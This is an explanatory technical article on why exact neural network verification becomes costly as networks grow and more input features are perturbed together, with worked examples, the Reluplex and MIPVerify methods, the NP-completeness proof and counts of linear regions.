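# Scalability limits of exact neural network verification as networks grow and more input features are perturbed together

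## What an exact verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and there are far too many slight variations of even a single photograph to try them all. Engineers want proofs for networks used in aircraft control, driving and medical diagnosis, where one bad output can do serious harm.

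An exact verifier, which many papers call "complete", is a program that, given enough time and memory, always returns either a proof of the property or an input that breaks it. The work can grow exponentially with the size of the network and with the number of input features that may vary together, and real runs often stop without an answer.

### Networks and queries

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry. Most work on exact verification concerns the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry, together with its ReLU, is called a neuron. The last layer usually has no activation function.

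A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so if we fix which ReLUs are on (z at or above zero) and which are off, the network is a single linear function. The list of ons and offs is called the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Minimising a linear function over one region is easy, but there can be a very large number of regions.

A verification query consists of a network f, a perturbation set X of inputs, and an output property Y. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) formulates the claim to be proved as follows: whenever x lies in X, f(x) lies in Y. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that in practice verifiers work on the negation, searching for an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If the verifier finds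 such an input, it has a counterexample. If it shows that none can exist, it has a proof. It may also end without an answer. A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because one run of the network confirms it, while a proof has to account for infinitely many inputs.

### Local robustness, one feature at a time and jointly

The most studied property is local robustness. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class y, the margin m(x) is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is locally robust at x₀ if m(x) is positive for every input x in the perturbation set, which contains all allowed changes to x₀. This set is usually a box, in which each feature may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others.

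Often only some features should move. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a restricted box for this case, in which each feature in a chosen set A may move by at most ε and all others keep their values in x₀. When k, the number of features in A, is two or more, the query concerns a joint perturbation, meaning that the features in A may change at the same time and in any combination.

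Suppose a verifier has proved, for each of k features separately, that changing that feature alone never changes the class. These k proofs do not add up to a proof for the joint perturbation. Take the margin

m(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

with x₀ = (0, 0) and each feature free to move within [−1, 1]. If x₁ moves alone, x₁ − 1 never rises above zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin stays at exactly 0.5. The same holds for x₂. Move both features to 1, though, and the ReLU outputs 1, the margin drops to −0.5 and the class changes. Neither feature has any effect at all by itself, so nothing in the two separate proofs even hints at the counterexample.

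Together, k one-feature proofs cover k line segments that cross at x₀, while a joint proof must cover the whole k-dimensional box. With two features, the segments form a plus sign inside a square, so the one-feature proofs don't establish the joint result. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outputs reachable under a joint perturbation include all those reachable by changing one feature at a time. A joint proof therefore covers each single feature, and adding a feature to A can enlarge the set of outputs the proof must cover but never shrink it.

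Statisticians know the same mistake from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. Andrea Saltelli warns in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) that moving one factor at a time gives good results only for linear models, and that with ten factors it leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. That figure equals the share of a ten-dimensional cube's volume that lies outside the largest ball that fits inside it. It understates the unexplored share, because moving one factor at a time covers only line segments, which have no volume.

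The effect also occurs in trained networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban test a small nine-input classifier trained on breast cancer data, using ε = 0.6 for the perturbations. Their verifier proves robustness when features 1 to 5 and 8 may change together. It runs out of time when features 1 to 5 and 7 may change, and finds a counterexample when features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 may change.

### A network small enough to check by hand

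Consider two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and three ReLUs:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂
- z₃ = x₁ + 2

Their outputs after the ReLU are h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the margin is m = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 0.5. The property to prove is that m stays above zero on the whole box.

The approach that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the layers. To find the lower limit of a sum, it uses the lower limit of each added term and the upper limit of each subtracted term. This gives z₁ between −1 and 3, z₂ between −2 and 2, and z₃ between 1 and 3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0, 3], h₂ in [0, 2] and h₃ in [1, 3]. The margin then lies between 0 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 3 − 0 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.5. That range contains both negative and positive numbers, so it doesn't show whether the margin can be negative.

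The limit of −1.5 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, but no input produces that pair. h₂ reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, which makes h₁ equal 3. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the sum x₁ + x₂. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this kind of pair in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to build test cases that are true by construction and hard to prove. Interval arithmetic can lose precision this way even without a ReLU. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ over the same box. Their sum is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

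An exact method then splits the problem into cases. The third ReLU needs no split because z₃ never falls below 1, so it is always on. The first two neurons are unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. A proof must consider both possibilities for each, which makes four cases.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in this case | Margin there | Smallest value |
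|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + 2.5 | 1.5 |
| on | off | −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 | 0.5 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ < −1 | x₁ + 1.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

In each row the margin is a linear function on a region with straight edges, so finding its minimum is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The last row is empty because x₁ + x₂ cannot be below −1 and at least 0 at once. The smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.5, so the four checks prove that the property is true.

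With u unstable neurons, the list has 2ᵘ rows, so fifty unstable neurons give about 10¹⁵ rows. Many rows will be empty, as the last one was here, but identifying them also takes computation. Good verifiers avoid checking most of the list, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Soundness, completeness and the clock

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. In the example, it correctly bounded the margin between −1.5 and 5.5, but those bounds did not settle whether the property holds. The case-by-case check is both sound and complete. A sound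 but incomplete verifier can still be very useful because its proofs are as valid as those of a complete one, though it may answer "unknown" about a property that holds.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary considerably between papers. Liu and colleagues treat termination as a third requirement, separate from the other two. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. Under that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though unsound.

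A guarantee to finish in finite time is weak, because that time can be longer than anyone will wait. De Palma and colleagues give two versions of the same search procedure, one with a time limit and one without. The version with the limit checks the elapsed time before it divides a problem into further cases, and returns "inconclusive" if the limit has passed, so it no longer guarantees an answer. Practical implementations typically include a time limit or cap the number of cases instead. An exact verifier with a time limit is therefore still sound, but in practice it is incomplete.

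A run that reaches its time limit without an answer is a timeout. A timeout doesn't show whether the property holds, because the verifier may have been close to either a proof or a counterexample. How often timeouts happen depends on the queries as much as on the tool. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a limit of 45 seconds per query left about 1% of instances undecided for networks that classify handwritten digits, and 5% for a network that processes camera images from a taxiing aircraft.

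*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each instance in the field's annual competition as a property, a network and a timeout. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which seems an appropriate penalty for a tool whose purpose is certainty.

The usual soundness guarantees apply to an idealised network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results and makes the order of operations matter. Szász and colleagues show that in double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. They used such differences to build networks that behave correctly in real arithmetic but incorrectly on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested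 missed the problem. They also argue that proofs about the deployed network would take considerably more computation, so measurements on idealised networks, if anything, underestimate the computation required.

Some of these problems are being fixed. The query language that most tools now accept used to have no way to specify which kind of numbers the user meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit number types and a formal meaning for each query. The competition now rejects any counterexample whose input lies even slightly outside the perturbation set, and it recomputes the output in one fixed software environment. Verifiers can still contain ordinary programming errors. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made a popular verifier report proofs of false properties, and its developers have since fixed the bug.

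### Measures of size

A query can be large in several ways, and a query that is large in one way may not be large in another. The worked network has 3 neurons and 13 parameters (weights and biases, including zeros), and these numbers are the same for every query. The other measures depend on the query. Here, 2 neurons are unstable, k = 2 features may change, and each of those features has an interval of width 2.

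The number of unstable neurons depends on the perturbation set as well as the network. If x₂ is held at 0 and only x₁ varies, z₁ ranges from 0 to 2. Since z₁ is never negative, only the second neuron is still unstable, and the verifier has to check two cases instead of four. If both inputs vary but each interval is narrowed to [−0.4, 0.4], z₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1.8, and again only one neuron is unstable. Perturbing more features or widening the intervals can make more neurons unstable, which is one way a larger k increases the computation required.

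Parameter count can be a very poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Troxell and colleagues constructed networks whose first layers map the entire perturbation set to a single point, so the rest of the network, however large, is constant on that set. Of the five verifiers they ran, one could not process these networks, and the other four each proved all five instances, in under six seconds on average.

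## The first exact solvers and the proof of hardness, 2010 to 2019

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method for checking neural networks automatically. Their networks used the sigmoid, an activation function with a smooth S-shaped curve. They replaced the curve with straight pieces and gave the resulting constraints to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. When the solver found a counterexample that worked for the straight pieces but not for the real network, they refined the pieces and ran the solver again. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, count this among the earliest work on complete verification. The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer and at most 20 hidden neurons, according to Katz,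 Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*.

A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so it needs no such refinement. But a general-purpose solver may have to try all 2ⁿ on-off combinations of n ReLUs, an approach Katz and colleagues found practical only for very small networks. They designed Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") to delay deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as possible.

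### How Reluplex works

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It gives every variable a current value and a lower and upper limit. It stores each equation as a difference that must stay at zero, so a violated equation is treated as another value outside its limits. The algorithm repairs one value at a time by moving it back inside its limits and adjusting a related variable to compensate, which may push another value out of range. If a value is out of range and none of the variables it depends on has room to move in the right direction, the constraints have no solution.

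Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for the input of the ReLU and h for its output. It temporarily allows pairs in which h differs from max(0, z), just as simplex temporarily allows values outside their limits. It repairs such a pair by changing h to match z, or z to match h, and then returns to the ordinary simplex steps if the change violates another constraint.

Katz and colleagues work through an example in which the input x lies in [0, 1]. Two ReLUs receive z₁ = x and z₂ = −x and produce h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. The query is whether y can lie in [0.5, 1]. All values start at 0.

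| Repair | Change | What is now broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bring y up to its lower limit | y = 0.5 | y = h₁ + h₂ |
| Restore the output equation | h₁ = 0.5 | h₁ = max(0, z₁) |
| Repair the first ReLU pair | z₁ = 0.5 | z₁ = x |
| Restore the first input equation | x = 0.5 | z₂ = −x |
| Restore the second input equation | z₂ = −0.5 | nothing |

The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, which matches the current value of h₂. Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without fixing in advance which ReLUs are on.

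Repairs can also repeat endlessly, with the fix for one constraint breaking another and vice versa. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU pair and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into two branches, one requiring z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0. A proof requires a contradiction in every branch. In the worst case Reluplex splits on every neuron and has to check all 2ⁿ cases, but it doesn't split on a ReLU whose repair count stays below five.

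Two additions make the search much shorter. While it runs, Reluplex uses the equations to derive tighter limits for the variables, which can make further splits unnecessary. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits determined the state of all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it, so if it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three at once.

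The implementation used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have slowed the millions of simplex steps by a factor of ten or more. Every 5,000 steps, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### The ACAS Xu study

Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice, but it took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs score the possible advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the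 left or right), and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues first tested the solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours per query. Of four SMT solvers, two solved none of the queries and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each.

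Reluplex was then used to check ten properties that matter for the collision-avoidance system, in 171 queries. One property states that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks, in about five minutes each on average. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this one for 41 networks, in 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the remaining four. One proof about a single network took 50 hours. Five of the 171 queries timed out. After 11 hours of search, Reluplex also found a real fault, an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the lookup table.

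The 41 proofs that averaged 2.7 hours needed about 37,000 splits each. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, so Reluplex avoided checking almost all of them.

A smaller experiment shows how quickly solving time grows with the size of the perturbation set. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five input points, letting all five features of each point change together by up to δ. For one of these points, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. The proof took about 2,400 times as long when the intervals were ten times as wide, with the same network and number of features.

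The best tools now solve these queries easily. The 2026 competition used 186 of them, testing the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. All three ran on machines with graphics processors and combined branch and bound with faster ways of computing bounds than Reluplex used.

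### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that no such progress can remove the worst case. They showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them.

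The proof translates 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false, grouped into clauses of three. Each entry in a clause is a variable or its negation, and a clause is true if at least one of its entries is true. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with four variables and three clauses:

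(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

To build the network, write 1 for true and 0 for false and give each variable its own input. Three small pieces of network, usually called gadgets, then do the logic:

- The negation of x is 1 − x.
- A clause with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This equals 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 if at least one entry is 1.
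- The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

With A, B and C true and D false, the sum is 3 and the formula is true. If B becomes false, the second clause fails and the sum drops to 2.

The construction so far works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but the network also accepts the numbers in between. If every input is ½, every entry of every clause is also ½, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and outputs 1. Every formula would then appear to have a solution, including those that have none. The construction must also rule out fractional inputs, and interval bounds can't do this because an interval that contains 0 and 1 also contains ½.

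Katz and colleagues added a further gadget for each input, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to allow only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that it doesn't: at x = ½ both ReLUs output 0, which satisfies the requirement, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

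The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and ½. The whole expression is therefore zero exactly when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces the input to be a truth value.

Sälzer and Lange go on to compress the construction into a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let the formula have n variables and m clauses, let each input lie in [0, 1], and write sⱼ for the sum of the three entries of clause j. The output is

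y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

Each bracket is at most ½ and reaches ½ only if that input is 0 or 1. The terms in the second sum can only lower y, and when all inputs are 0 or 1, these terms are all zero exactly when every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 if the formula has a solution, and stays below n/2 otherwise. A verifier that proves y is always less than n/2 therefore proves that the formula has no solution. The example above needs 2n + m = 11 ReLUs, and the target value is 2. The satisfying assignment gives y = 2, the one with B false gives y = 1, and setting all inputs to ½ now gives y = 0.

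NP-completeness also requires that every "yes" instance have a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample as the certificate, but did not show that one of polynomial length always exists. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. Fixing the pattern reduces the problem to a linear programme, which is solvable in polynomial time. It follows that a counterexample of polynomial length also exists.

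The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no exact verifier can finish in polynomial time on every query. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks, such as those with a single hidden layer or those whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

The hardness proof does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The weights in its construction encode a logical formula, and all of the network's ReLUs are unstable over the box, whereas a small perturbation of a photograph may leave most of a trained network's ReLUs fixed. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, however large the rest of the query is. The construction also does not establish hardness for a fixed, small number of inputs, because it uses one input per variable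 of the formula.

Such networks are also used to test verifiers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, encoded with gadgets modelled on those of Katz and colleagues. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones, so a wrong answer reveals a bug in the verifier.

### Verification as a mixed-integer programme

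A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have used MILP solvers for decades to plan routes and schedules, and several groups realised that a ReLU network can also be written as a MILP. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) made this approach much faster with their verifier, MIPVerify.

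Suppose that the input z of an unstable neuron lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. MIPVerify describes the neuron's output h with four inequalities and one variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0, so the ReLU is off. In each case the other two inequalities rule out no values that the ReLU allows, so the encoding is exact. It needs one binary variable for each unstable neuron and none for stable neurons, which are always on or always off.

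The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear programme. If that relaxation doesn't settle the query, the solver fixes one a to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, then repeats the process in each. When a can be fractional, the four inequalities allow every point (z, h) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), while the real ReLU follows only two of its sides. The area of the triangle is −l·u/2. For z between −2 and 2, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1 at an input of 0, although the true output is 0. Narrowing the limits to −1 and 1 reduces the largest false output at that input to 0.5 and the area to a quarter of its previous value.

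Tighter limits therefore shrink the triangles, so each linear programme gives a more accurate answer. When tightening moves a limit past zero, the neuron also becomes stable and no longer needs a binary variable.

Computing tight limits also takes time, so Tjeng and colleagues work in stages, a method they call progressive bounds tightening. They begin with interval arithmetic, which is very fast. If it shows that a neuron is stable, they stop there, because a tighter limit would change nothing. They solve linear programmes to obtain tighter limits only for the remaining neurons.

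They tested each idea by removing it, using a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Solving linear programmes for every neuron straight away raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits over all possible images, rather than over the small perturbation set, raised it to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric limit, −M and M, as several earlier encodings had done, raised it to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out.

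MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters the class assigned by small digit classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from differences in hardware. They also determined, for the first time, the exact share of test images on which a digit classifier can be fooled when every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be fooled on 4.38% of the images, and they proved it robust on all the remaining ones. A strong search for counterexamples had missed some of these failures, finding only 4.11%. Checking all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

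The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs, and the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of the test images. This share is low partly because the network misclassified 73% of the images without any perturbation, and a misclassified image is its own counterexample, so it needs no search. Among the images that did need a search, about 1.1% timed out. This is a very good result for a network of that size, though its developers had trained it specifically to be easy to prove robust.

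Like the parameter count, the number of ReLUs turned out to be a poor guide to the time needed. Tjeng and colleagues compared several digit classifiers under the same perturbation of 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
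| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different robustness bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs took nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The number of unstable neurons explains much of this but not all, since the slowest network had fewer of them than the adversarially trained one. Tjeng and colleagues also point to the number of classes the solver can ignore because the limits show they can never have the highest score. The limits ruled out no classes in the slowest network and between three and seven on average in the others.

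α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, still applies a MILP encoding to smaller networks, with limits it obtains from bound propagation.

### What stayed unsolved with hours per query

The network with 500 ReLUs was also where MIPVerify most often ran out of time. About one image in six was still undecided after 1,200 seconds, so Tjeng and colleagues could only say that between 14.36% and 30.81% of the images were vulnerable. An incomplete verifier designed for that kind of network had already proved 372 of the undecided images robust.

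In the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) gave MIPVerify more time, 38,400 CPU seconds per image, or more than ten and a half hours on one core. König also gave 14,400 CPU seconds per query to Venus, another MILP-based verifier, which discards combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together and can split the input ranges. König ran both tools on all 10,000 test images with the 500-ReLU network and with mnistnet, a smaller digit classifier from the developers of Venus, and also ran Venus on 172 ACAS Xu queries.

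The commercial MILP solver inside both verifiers has 62 settings that affect its speed, and König tested how much tuning them could help. No single combination of settings worked well across queries. One combination could be 500 times faster than the default on one query but time out on another that the default solved. König therefore used an automatic procedure to select up to four complementary combinations and ran them in parallel, within the same total CPU time as the default.

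| Verifier and network | CPU seconds per query | Unsolved with default settings | Unsolved with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, 500-ReLU network | 38,400 | 17.66% | 14.96% |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 38,400 | 1.57% | 1.38% |
| Venus, 500-ReLU network | 14,400 | 9.76% | 6.10% |
| Venus, mnistnet | 14,400 | 1.63% | 0.58% |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 14,400 | 1.75% | 1.17% |

The default figures for MIPVerify come from single-core runs. When all 32 cores worked on one image for 1,200 seconds, the same total CPU time as a single-core run, 21.29% of the images for the 500-ReLU network stayed unsolved. Running many queries in parallel was a better use of the hardware than using every core on one query. Even so, the single-core runs used more than two years of processor time on the 1,766 images they left unsolved.

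MIPVerify is missing from the ACAS Xu row because it reached the limit of 38,400 CPU seconds on more than 80% of those queries, too many for the tuning procedure to work. These networks have only 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so the more likely cause is not their size but the wide ranges of speeds, distances and angles that many of the properties cover. Over such ranges, the bounds on each neuron are loose and few ReLUs are stable, so MIPVerify loses the advantage that made it fast on small image perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested splitting the input ranges as future work. Venus, which can do this, left fewer than 2% of the ACAS Xu queries unsolved with less than half the CPU time.

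## Why each additional perturbed feature raises the cost

With everything else equal, adding a feature to a joint perturbation usually increases the computation needed for a proof. It makes more neurons unstable, loosens the relaxation of each one, lets their states combine in more ways, and multiplies the boxes that a verifier gets by dividing up the inputs. But k, the number of features that may change, is not enough to predict how much computation a query needs. MIPVerify settled most queries about digit images in which all 784 pixels could change at once, yet it timed out on most ACAS Xu queries, which have only five inputs.

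### Wider intervals and more unstable neurons

At the unperturbed point x₀, the input z of a first-layer neuron has some value, which we can call its centre value. If each feature in the chosen set A may move by up to ε, z can move away from the centre value by at most

r = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the neuron's weight for feature i and the sum runs over the features in A. This limit is exact, because each feature can move in whichever direction its weight requires. The neuron is unstable if r is larger than the distance from its centre value to zero. Every extra feature with a non-zero weight increases r, so it can make a stable neuron unstable but never the reverse.

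Suppose a layer has 40 neurons with centre values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 4.0. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.5, each perturbed feature adds 0.05 to r. With ten perturbed features, r is 0.5, which is enough to push the neurons at 0.1 to 0.4 below zero. The neuron at 0.5 just reaches zero and stays on.

| k | r | Unstable neurons | On-off combinations | Limit on total relaxation error |
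|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 9 | 512 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 19 | 524,288 | 12.8 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 39 | about 550 billion | 52.3 |

Going from 10 features to 80 makes about ten times as many neurons unstable and multiplies the on-off combinations by 34 billion.

This growth depends on the shape of the perturbation set. A box lets every feature move by the full ε at once. If ε instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), r would be 0.05·√k, and only four neurons would be unstable at k = 80.

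Trained networks have uneven weights, so some features add much more to r than others. This may partly explain why De Palma and colleagues could prove robustness for one set of six features in the breast cancer classifier described earlier but ran out of time on another.

### Looser relaxations

The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has its largest error at z = 0. For a neuron with lower limit l and upper limit u, this error is −l·u/(u − l), or (r² − c²)/(2r) when the interval has centre c and half-width r. For the neuron with centre 0.1, the error is 0.24 when k = 10 and about 2.0 when k = 80. The error therefore grows for neurons that were already unstable as more neurons become unstable.

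The last column of the table adds up these errors over all unstable neurons. If a neuron in the next layer adds the 40 outputs with a weight of 1 each, this total is the most the relaxation can overstate its input. The total roughly quadruples each time k doubles, because about twice as many neurons are unstable and each adds about twice as much error. The actual error may be smaller, because it reaches the total only if a single input puts every unstable neuron at zero.

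Later layers then start from ranges that are too wide. Some of their neurons look unstable even though no allowed input switches them, and the verifier relaxes these too, which adds more error. By the last layer, the bound on the margin can be so loose that the verifier must split many neurons before it can prove anything.

### More regions

The table counts all 2ᵘ combinations of u unstable neurons. If few features may change, many of these combinations cannot occur.

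The features outside A keep their values, so they only add constants to the biases of the first layer, and the query concerns a network with k inputs. A first-layer neuron switches on or off where z = 0. With one input this is a point, with two a line, with three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. On a line, n points leave n + 1 pieces. In a plane, the nth line crosses the earlier lines in at most n − 1 points, which cut it into n pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. The same reasoning in k dimensions gives a maximum of

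R(n, k) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n.

For 40 hyperplanes, the maximum is 41 regions at k = 1, 821 at k = 2, 760,099 at k = 5 and about 1.2 billion at k = 10. At k = 40 the maximum is 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and perturbing more features doesn't raise it, because every on-off combination is already possible. Networks can stay well below the maximum. The small network worked through by hand earlier had two unstable neurons and two inputs, so the formula allows four regions. It had only three because its two switching lines were parallel.

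In the table above, k is always larger than the number of unstable neurons, so the formula does not lower the maximum number of regions. It can lower the maximum when only a few features change, but by a large amount. For the same layer, suppose only ten features can change and ε is 4 instead of 0.5. Then r is 4.0, as it was with 80 features, and 39 neurons are unstable. The formula allows at most 930 million regions, compared with 550 billion for 80 features. But 930 million is still about 1,800 times the maximum for 40 features at ε = 0.5, so a large perturbation of a few features can be harder to verify than a small perturbation of many.

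With several layers, the regions multiply. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a procedure that lists them all:

1. List the regions into which the first layer's hyperplanes cut the input space.
2. Inside each region the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer also switch on hyperplanes there. Use these to cut the region into smaller ones.
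3. Use linear programming to discard the pieces that are empty or flat, and continue with the next layer.
4. In each final region the whole network is linear. Solve one linear programme for each output constraint to see whether the region contains a counterexample.

Each layer of n neurons cuts each existing region into at most R(n, k) pieces, so a network with L hidden layers has at most R(n, k)^L regions. For fixed k and L, this bound grows no faster than n^(kL), where the exponent is the number of perturbed features k times the depth L.

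The procedure is exact, and if k and L are fixed, its running time is polynomial in the size of the network. With two perturbed features and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, there are at most 500,501 regions, which a computer can easily check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. R(50, 5) is about 2.4 million, so the limit is its sixth power, about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations of 300 ReLUs, but still too many to list. A sixth input would raise the limit to about 4 × 10⁴³.

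### More boxes

A verifier can also split the input intervals, which narrows the range of every neuron that depends on them. Splitting each of the k intervals in half gives 2ᵏ boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 65,536 for 16 features and about 10²³⁶ for a digit image with 784 pixels.

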